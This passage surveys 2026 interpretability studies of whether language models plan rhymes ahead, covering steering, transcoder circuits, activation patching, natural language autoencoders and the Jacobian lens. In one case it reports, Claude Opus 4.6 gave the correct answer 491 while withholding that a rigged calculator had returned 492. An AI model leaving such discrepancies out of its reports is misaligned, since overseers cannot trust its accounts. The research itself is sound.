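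The conclusion that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion weights is also based on a test without verse. The models answered questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the end of the question changed how often each noun appeared, and in all 23 models it shifted the choice between "a" and "an" to match. Since the article comes before the noun, this is a small case of an expected word affecting the word before it.

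### A partial repeat and an objection about steering strength

Éric Jacopin repeated part of Maar and colleagues' rhyme study for *Planning or Improvisation?*. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering reduced the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%, and all six lines that changed stopped rhyming. This confirms that steering disrupts rhyming, but not that it produces the intended rhyme. Jacopin used a layer four fifths of the way through each model, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer.

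Jacopin objects that the same multiplier produces very different strengths in different models. The vector it multiplies had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. But Maar and colleagues have a reason for using one multiplier. The vector is the difference between a model's average activations for the two rhyme families, so a multiplier of 1 moves an activation by exactly that difference. If Gemma's activations are larger overall, its longer vector need not have a stronger effect.

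That reply doesn't account for all of Jacopin's results. At a multiplier of 1, steering increased Gemma 2 2B's rhyme rate by 20 percentage points, and the effects in Gemma and Llama still went in opposite directions after he matched the size of the change. A ranking of models by how well steering works is therefore less reliable than the finding that a particular model can be steered.

### The rhyming circuit in Qwen3

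Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They had the 32-billion-weight version write 985 first lines on 43 topics, from first love to the weather. The 14-billion-weight model completed about 60% of these with an exact rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit," while the smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing."

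They then made attribution graphs for the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. The larger models shared a circuit, which the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid" illustrates:

1. At the end of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent the sound of "stayed". Qwen3 represents this sound in two parts, the vowel and the final consonant.
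2. The model writes the first part of the second line with little sign of a plan.
3. As the line approaches its end, "near end of line" features become active.
4. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features mark the right position. Attention copies the sound features into the second line.
5. The sound features stay active until the model writes a word that rhymes, here "laid". End-of-line features then lead it to end the line.

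Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so they cannot establish the fourth step. Hanna and Ameisen tested that step, and the roles of the other features, by changing activations in couplets that the models had already rhymed correctly. Accuracy on these couplets is therefore 100% without intervention. The table covers the models with more than 0.6 billion weights.

| Change | Effect on the second line |
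|---|---|
| Reverse the end-of-line features at the end of the first line | Rhymes less than 20% of the time |
| Reverse the near-end features throughout the second line | Rhymes less than 20% of the time |
| Strengthen the near-end features early in the second line | A rhyme appears more than two tokens early |
| Redirect five heads away from the end of the first line | Rhymes 20 to 30 points more often than with reversed near-end features, but far below 100% |

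The researchers set features to −5 times their normal value to reverse them and to 5 times that value to strengthen them. The text stayed fluent when the rhymes disappeared, so the changes had not simply broken the model. When the near-end features were strengthened, models often rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Redirecting the five heads changed very little else in the model, so this is good evidence that attention retrieves the sound, though other heads or routes must contribute.

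In Qwen3, features that track the approaching end of the line determine when the model retrieves the sound. A similar mechanism might keep Claude 3.5 Haiku from writing its planned word, "rabbit", until after "starving", but no experiment in these studies tests this.

### Planning forward but hardly backward

The sound features at the end of the first line are the most likely place for a plan in this circuit. To test them, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original sound features by −3 and added those of another couplet, multiplied by 7. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines then rhymed with the other couplet, which is fairly high given that these models normally rhyme about 60% of the time. The steered lines also diverged from the originals sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling, at least in the models with 8 and 14 billion weights.

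A change in the earlier words does not by itself show backward planning, because the new words may suit the new rhyme no better than the old ones did. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it supplied the missing word. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. Without steering, it completed nearly 60% of the steered lines with the original rhyme. The changes to the earlier words apparently did little to make the new rhyme more likely.

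Some of the graphs for the 14-billion-weight model did contain features for a particular word that were active shortly before the model wrote it. One promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call these possible local planning features, because they might shape a short phrase but not a whole line. They tested these features in fragments of children's stories, where the model did not need to rhyme. Strengthening the "night" feature changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night".

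Even in the largest model Hanna and Ameisen traced, only about 10% of the steered texts were coherent and contained both the intended word and earlier words adapted to fit it. The share grew with model size, so they think the features may be an early form of a mechanism that works more reliably in larger models.

Their simpler tasks show the same trend more clearly. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the model with 14 billion weights got most of the "an" cases right. In a similar task, models had to choose "is" or "are" before a number they got by subtraction. Smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't anticipate the result when choosing the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

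Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because a model has to learn it separately for each kind of context. For example, choosing between "a" and "an" involved different circuits from writing couplets. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. The preceding words always come from the training text, so a model that would have written "a" still predicts "accountant" after "an". They expect training on text the model has written itself to encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from its own earlier choices.

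### Information at the line break that most models do not use

Ma and Rui distinguished two findings that are easy to confuse. A position has what they call a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations there much better than from those at other positions. The position is a causally active planning site only if replacing its activations makes the model write a different rhyme. They applied both tests to 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights.

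Each model completed 1,200 couplets, 1,000 for training the probes and 200 for testing them. The rhyming word came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In the large models, probes at the line break predicted this word far better than probes at the first token of the second line. If a model just accumulated information as it went along, the later probe should have done better, because it was closer to the rhyme.

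The gap between the two probes grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights had no clear gap, but the largest model in each family had one. Judging by the probes alone, all three families would appear to develop planning at the line break as model size increases.

The patching experiment gave a different result. Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the residual stream at one position from one line into the other, then counted how often the model's next line rhymed with the last word of the line they had copied from, drawing 20 samples for each pair. A successful patch from "fear" into "fright" produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table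 shows the results of replacing the activations at every layer of one position.

| Model | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. In two of the models, Ma and Rui also replaced the activations at the last word with zeros or with those from an unrelated sentence about the weather. This almost never produced the other rhyme, so the effect depends on the particular sound and not on disturbing the activations.

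Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time shows that the position controlling the rhyme changes partway through the model. Up to about layer 30 of 62, a patch at the first line's last word changes the rhyme, and a patch at the line break does little. Around layer 30 this reverses, and at layer 33 a patch at the line break produces the other rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. By then attention has copied the sound to the line break, and the model uses that copy when it writes the second line. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the last word remains the effective position to patch at every layer.

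They traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing any single head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word. When they replaced all five heads' outputs with ones that reflected a change only at the last word, the model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

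The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. But the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the rest is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty, and Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they steered with average differences instead of patching. They do not know what in Gemma's design or training causes the difference.

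### What a failed patch leaves open

The line break in Qwen3 32B contains information about the rhyme, even if the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui suggest that this information could be a side effect of attention. If the line break attends strongly to the last word for any reason, some record of the word's sound will end up there, and a probe will detect it.

The failed patches leave the original sound in place at the last word, where every token of the second line can still attend to it. They therefore show only that the line break cannot override the last word in these models. The record at the line break might still give the rhyme a little support in a normal run, when both positions carry the same rhyme.

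The positive result for Gemma 3 27B is also not conclusive. Ma and Rui point out that a patched representation could influence the output even if the model doesn't use it in a normal run. The handoff makes this less likely, since patches at the last word stop working just as patches at the line break start to work. But Maar and colleagues found that the same model still rhymes well when it cannot attend to the line break, so it must be able to fall back on the last word.

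Dong and colleagues had used probes to predict which animal a model would put in a story. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the probing and similarly found that activations can contain information the model doesn't use. When they replaced all the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the stories, and most stories kept their original one. Many of the sentences would have suited several animals anyway, such as one in which "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage.

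### Why the three verdicts differ

The three studies do not mean the same thing by planning, and they intervene on different things.

| Study | What it counts | Intervention | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | An early representation of some property of the later word, such as its sound, that affects the ending and the words before it | Add an average rhyme difference at the last word or line break | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion weights | All of them plan, and larger ones do so more |
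| Hanna and Ameisen | An early representation that causes a specific word or concept and also produces a context suited to it | Suppress and inject transcoder features | 5 Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | The larger ones plan forward, but seldom backward over several tokens |
| Ma and Rui | A position whose activations redirect the rhyme when replaced | Patch activations from another first line | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion weights | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the line break, and the others use the last word |

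The sharpest disagreement is about whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for its rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, as did Hanna and Ameisen, and both groups removed the last word of a line to see how the model would replace it. Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and stopped steering, so only the remaining words could favour the rhyme, and even slight preparation would show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering strongly towards the new rhyme, which could produce it after almost any line and hide slight preparation. Their result is good evidence against the claim that the line depends heavily on its ending, but weaker evidence against the claim that a few words just before the ending were chosen to fit it.

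Both results could therefore be right. If a Qwen3 model writes half a line freely, retrieves the sound and then adjusts the last phrase to rhyme, its fragments will lead back to that rhyme more often than chance, but a graph of the whole line will still show little planning at the beginning.

Ma and Rui do not settle this question, because they measured only how the lines ended. A model could copy the rhyme sound to its activations at the line break, leave it unused for most of the line, and select the rhyming word only at the end. Such a model would have a causally active planning site by Ma and Rui's definition but would still be improvising by the original couplet study's definition.

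Among these open models, Gemma 3 27B comes closest to what Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its activations at the line break affect the rhyme, and steering them can shift the model somewhat towards "light" over "night". The strongest evidence in Haiku came from suppressing the word the model had planned. The Gemma experiments instead replaced one rhyme sound with another or steered the model towards a word the researchers had chosen. They do not show whether Gemma's activations at the line break represent a particular planned word or only the rhyme sound.

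## May to July 2026: translating activations into words

In most of the rhyme experiments on open models, researchers first guessed what to look for, such as a rhyme sound, and then built a probe or a steering vector for it. Features found by a transcoder require less guesswork, but someone still has to work out what each one represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. One of the paper's first examples was the couplet about the carrot.

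### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to explain a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one of the token vectors. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this description alone. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one the activation came from, followed by a trained conversion that produces the estimate.

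If $h$ is the activation, $z$ a description that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ the activation that the reconstructor builds from that description, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the squared error, averaged over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. A sparse autoencoder has a similar loss, but it passes the information through a list of feature activations instead of text.

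Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error between its estimate and the real activation. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is separate words, not numbers that training can adjust slightly. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to a smaller reconstructor error.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the rebuilding improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read thousands of text snippets and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both models on these summaries first, then trained them together with a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting too far from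 its earlier style. Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so the summaries are guesses.

The main measure of success is the share of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Autoencoders trained only on Claude's summaries scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished ones scored 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the text's meaning rather than on a hidden code.

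The method takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Describing the activations at all 22 positions before "rabbit" would take about 11,000 tokens for a single layer.

### The couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the verbalizer on Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it," about two thirds of the way through the layers. Its output described the text as humorous verse, probably about a rabbit, and suggested several endings, including "For that is the habit of a rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found the same two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither word is in the prompt at that point.

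Much of the rest of the description was wrong. It included quoted lines that are not in the prompt, a mention of somebody painting in a white jacket, and a claim that "rabbit" was the word just before the line break.

To test whether the description had anything to do with the output, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two activations, and the researchers took the difference $\Delta$ between them. They then added this difference to the real activation, at the line break only:

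$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, Opus stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one they used, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

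A second experiment somewhat supports the first reason. The researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding a difference. This did not change what Opus wrote, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku write "mouse". For Haiku, they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The layer may therefore matter a great deal, although the two models could also plan differently.

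The Opus result is weaker evidence of planning than the earlier work on Haiku. The steering vector is half as long as the activation, which makes it a large disturbance. The published experiment steers only at the line break, so it doesn't show that this position is special in Opus. "Ferocious" also suits a mouse no better than "starving" does, whereas Haiku reworded its line to suit "habit".

### Could the verbalizer have found the rhyme itself?

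The vector the researchers added depends only on the two texts. Somebody could write one paragraph about a rabbit and another about a mouse without looking at the activation, give both to the reconstructor, and perhaps get a similar vector. The steering test therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect Opus's output roughly in line with the words' meaning. It is much weaker evidence that the verbalizer got "rabbit" from the activation.

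Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things the activation does not encode. It is a copy of Opus, so it can rhyme. Suppose the activation recorded only that the text is a couplet, that it mentions a carrot and that its first line ends in "grab it". The verbalizer might infer "rabbit" from those three facts, as most people could. One way to check would be to remove the representation of "rabbit" from the activation, leave the sound and subject of the first line in place, and see whether the description still mentions a rabbit.

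Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector might simply have made Opus more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. The researchers therefore ran a test in which the edit did not name the new answer. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula. Steering with the difference made Opus give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

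This is better evidence that an edit can change something the model relies on when it chooses its answer. But Opus's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. A similar test for the couplet would describe a small animal that eats cheese, without naming it, and check whether the line ends in "mouse".

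### Descriptions that are false but still useful

Statements about what a model is planning are harder to check than statements about the text it has read, which can be compared with the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model judge statements of the second kind for Opus 4.6. About 64% of those about the text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those that named a person or thing and 24% of those about finer details. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

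True statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers advise readers to trust recurring themes over single details. This advice is less helpful for the couplet, because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku were active only at the line break. An accurate description of such a plan might therefore not recur at neighbouring tokens.

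Other researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's starting summaries. They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. In one run, they added to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 steps of joint training, presumably because a sentence that is always the same does not help to rebuild the activations. In another run, they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false.

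| Starting summaries | Share of variance explained after training | Plausible statements before joint training | Plausible statements after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements about the text were false. Joint training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate than it had been at the start.

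One likely explanation is that the false summaries still contained useful information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else, and its inventions were often close to the topic. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. So a reconstructor can apparently get most of its accuracy from one correct detail and a vague theme.

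These were small autoencoders for a fairly old model, trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used. The descriptions for Opus are much more accurate, even though its autoencoder explains a smaller share of the variance (0.61). This suggests that the rebuilding score is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in three open models, invented statements became more common as rebuilding improved. In the Claude models, the rate stayed roughly flat.

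*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this problem is built into the method. Rebuilding an activation from a text tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A text can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it.

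To make the descriptions more reliable, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first recover the source text from the activation and then have a separate model answer questions about the recovered text, which people can inspect. This may well reduce invented details. But we already know the first line of the couplet, and recovering it more accurately would not show whether the model has already chosen "rabbit". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether the individual claims in a description are faithful from whether the description captures what the model goes on to compute, and examines only the first.

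Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is an online demonstration that lets anyone try the method on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model with 70 billion weights. It includes an example about planning in poetry and a warning that the explanations can be wrong. Gemma 3 27B would be particularly good for checking descriptions of a plan, because Ma and Rui were able to change its rhymes at the line break.

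### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a simpler method that leaves less room for invention. It identifies the words that an activation generally makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. The method refines the logit lens by estimating what the remaining layers do on average instead of ignoring them.

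Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The numbers in the last layer will then change a little too, both at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The matrix of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over positions and over a thousand short texts gives one fixed matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right]$$

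To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

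Averaging separates a direction's general effect from its effects in a particular text. In one text, changing an activation may make "eight" more likely because the text asks how many legs a spider has. Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects mostly cancel out, leaving the tendency of certain directions to make the word "spider" itself more likely. Including later positions makes sense for a rhyme, which is several tokens ahead, although versions of the lens that used only the current position or only later ones gave fairly similar results.

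Because the lens is a fixed matrix for each layer, it cannot work out a rhyme from clues as a verbalizer might. But it can only list single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". Its lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and sometimes in later ones.

The lens also gives every token a direction at each layer, which researchers can use for steering. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually at most about 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variance. They compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one theory of the human brain makes a small amount of information available to many mental processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

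### What a model can do without these representations

A model has to identify the animal before it can complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's readings along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, a swap with a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer for that alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

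Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly in Sonnet 4.5. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens that the model was likely to produce next, so that the test would affect its reasoning and not just stop it from saying certain words.

The model still wrote fluently, and at most positions in ordinary documents its predictions changed much less than on questions that required two steps. On those questions, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the researchers used the widest range of layers. The model could still judge whether a text was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage. It also did much better on math problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the intermediate results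 were then in the text.

Writing sonnets was among the tasks that suffered badly. Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In a separate test, suppressing the J-space only slightly reduced the quality of short stories. That test covered only about the first third of the layers where the J-space is active, so it may have been a milder intervention. Verse may also need these representations more than prose does, perhaps because the model has to keep track of a rhyme. The sonnet score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether rhyme, metre or sense suffered most.

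### From "fight" to "light"

A more direct experiment on verse gave the model the first line "The soldier marched into the night,", which it normally continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light".

Both words rhyme with "night", so a change in the rhyme sound cannot explain the result. The exchange replaced one particular word with another, and the model also chose a different word to lead up to it. "Fight" was also present in the unaltered run, so this is better evidence of a plan than adding a word the model had not been considering. Maar and colleagues had only partial success when they tried to steer open models between "light" and "night" in a similar way.

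However, the only earlier word that changed was the one just before the rhyme, and the unchanged words "Prepared to face the" suit either ending. The researchers also made the exchange at every token position, so the experiment doesn't show whether the activations at the line break hold the plan. The result comes from one couplet, which they chose as an illustration.

They used a larger set of couplets to compare the lenses. For each one, they looked for a known intermediate word at the end of the first line, before the model had written the second. The Jacobian lens ranked these words substantially higher than the logit lens did. The tuned lens found almost none of them, because it was trained to predict the next token, which at that point is a line break.

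They also studied the carrot couplet. They gave an AI agent the text that Opus 4.6 had written, along with four claims about how the model had planned it, and asked the agent to investigate. The agent did about as well with lists from the Jacobian lens as with descriptions from the natural language autoencoder. This slightly weakens the suspicion that the verbalizer invented the rabbit plan, since the lens cannot rhyme. But the two results are not fully independent, because the agent could see the finished couplet and the researchers had taken the correct answers from the autoencoder study.

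### When a readable word is not a cause

The headline of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Such text can describe what an activation represents, but a causal account also has to identify what produced the representation, which later steps use it, and how the output would change without it.

The lens can reveal a representation that the model doesn't use for its current task. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and set it different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. When the model had to name a famous author in the passage's language, exchanging the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same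 exchange. The model represented the language in both cases, but used that particular representation only to name the author. The results were much the same for eight different passages.

Conversely, a model can use information that the lens does not show. For example, Claude uses a character count to break lines of prose at a fixed width. While Claude was continuing such a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. If a model keeps track of the beats left in a line of verse, the lens could miss that too.

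Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use their descriptions to form hypotheses to test. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. The researchers then made an attribution graph and found features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while Opus read the question. When Opus gave its answer, it attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the calculator's.

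No comparable graph exists for the couplet in Opus. The description at the line break includes "rabbit", but it doesn't show how "carrot" and "grab it" led to that word, or which attention heads retrieve it six tokens later. The Jacobian lens doesn't show this either. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they have not found what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They built some attribution graphs from lens directions, including one for an arithmetic problem, but most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activations that the lens could not translate into words.

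## September 2026: the line-break test in small models

Researchers tied the rhyme to the line break most directly by steering Claude 3.5 Haiku at one token position at a time. The end of the line changed only when they injected "green" at the line break. In September 2026, Éric Jacopin published *Planning or Improvisation?*, which describes a similar experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. He used six cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) that anyone can download, and ran everything on one consumer graphics card.

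Jacopin separates the result for Haiku into three claims:

1. Steering works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break, several tokens before the rhyme.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is weak evidence of planning. Steering a model that improvises could also work at only one position, the one just before the rhyme, because a change there directly affects the next word. Jacopin found support for the first claim in every model, but not for the other two.

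### Features that promote a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and used an attribution graph to trace it back to features. Jacopin had no tools for making such graphs with these CLTs on his hardware, so he started from the features. He compared the vector that each feature adds to the residual stream with the vector of every token, and kept the features whose vectors aligned most closely with that of an ordinary English word. He then used a pronouncing dictionary to group these words by rhyme. For Gemma 2 2B and a CLT with 426,000 features, this gave 98 words in 35 groups, one of which included "found", "round", "around" and "ground".

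Features chosen this way tend to make a word more likely as the next token. A model might use quite different features to represent a word it will write six tokens later.

The models are base models, not trained to follow instructions, and they do not rhyme when given a single line. Jacopin therefore used four-line poems that stop just before the last word. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", so a word like "out" would complete the rhyme. At one position, he suppressed the features for words ending in "-out" and injected the feature for "around", then measured the probability that the next token would be "around". He repeated this at every position and at eight strengths.

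### The position that works is the last one

In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 without steering. Steering at the last token of the prompt raised it to 0.48, but steering at any of the three line breaks had no effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering at the last token raised the probability of "that" from about one in a million to 0.85. The other five combinations of model, CLT and rhyme used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. The probability reached only 0.009 in the best of these and stayed below 0.000005 in the rest, all far too low to affect what the model writes.

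Jacopin also analysed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected word in Gemma and Llama. In 247 pairs, steering at the best position made the word more than ten times as likely as steering at a typical position did. In these pairs, the best position was always the last token.

In an April 2026 paper, Jacopin reported the same kind of peak as a replication of the Haiku result. He corrected this in July because the peak was at the end of the prompt and the line break had no effect. He had also read the CLT's input from the wrong point in each layer, which made some rhyme features look active at the last token when their true activation was zero.

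None of the features he suppressed or injected were active at the last token in any of the seven combinations. Suppressing an inactive feature removes nothing and just adds the negative of its vector. The experiment therefore does not repeat the most informative test in Haiku, which removed a "rabbit" feature that was active in the normal run.

### Random features and scrambled weights

A reviewer of an earlier version objected that a vector pointing towards a word will naturally have its largest effect at the last token, where it has a direct path to the output. To test this, Jacopin injected ten random features from the same layer in each of three combinations. Most of these features also peaked at the last token, where they promoted whatever word they pointed to. This happened with all ten features for Gemma, nine for Llama and six for Qwen3.

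The location of the peak therefore mostly results from how the experiment works, but its height depends on the feature. The chosen features raised the probability of their words to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.000004 in Gemma or 0.003 in Llama. In Qwen3 the chosen feature did only about four times as well as the best random one, so Jacopin doesn't count that as a specific effect.

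He also applied a version of the dead-salmon test. In copies of Gemma with random weights, the same steering multiplied the probability of "around" by at most 3.5. In copies whose trained weights he had shuffled, it multiplied the probability by at most 99, compared with nearly 10 million in the real model.

He had predicted that random features would raise the probability of the target word by a factor of less than ten, but the probability of common words such as "that" often rose by a factor of 10 to 200. Those probabilities still never exceeded 0.00007, and he switched to judging the results by absolute probability.

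### No excess of rhyme features at the line break

The third claim is that features for the coming rhyme are active at the line break. Jacopin counted all the active features there that promote the coming rhyme, not only those from his search. A feature qualified if at least two of its top 20 tokens belonged to the rhyme group, or if its direction was close enough to the target word's. For comparison, he made the same count at tokens in the middle of a line.

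In Gemma, none of the active features at the line breaks met this criterion, compared with 0.28% in the middle of a line. In Llama, 1.02% met it at the line breaks and 2.06% in the middle of a line. Jacopin's table shows a slightly higher rate at the line break in three of the Qwen3 combinations (for instance, 0.76% against 0.69%), although he writes that the rate was never higher there. Each combination had only one prompt, so such a small difference is not evidence of a plan.

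In Qwen3 1.7B, two features for the poem's own rhyme were active at line breaks. Suppressing them there while injecting the other word did not make that word more likely.

The count would miss a plan stored in features that don't promote rhyming words directly. For example, a feature might represent the sound of the ending in a form that later layers have to convert into words.

### Letting the model write the whole line

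A model has nothing to plan when the prompt stops just before the rhyme, so Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, steered at the line break and let the models write the fourth line. This is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues did. He collected 8,640 lines, a quarter without steering, a quarter with both suppression and injection, and half with only one of the two. He also added a second CLT for Gemma, with 2.5 million features, in which each rhyming word he found has its own feature.

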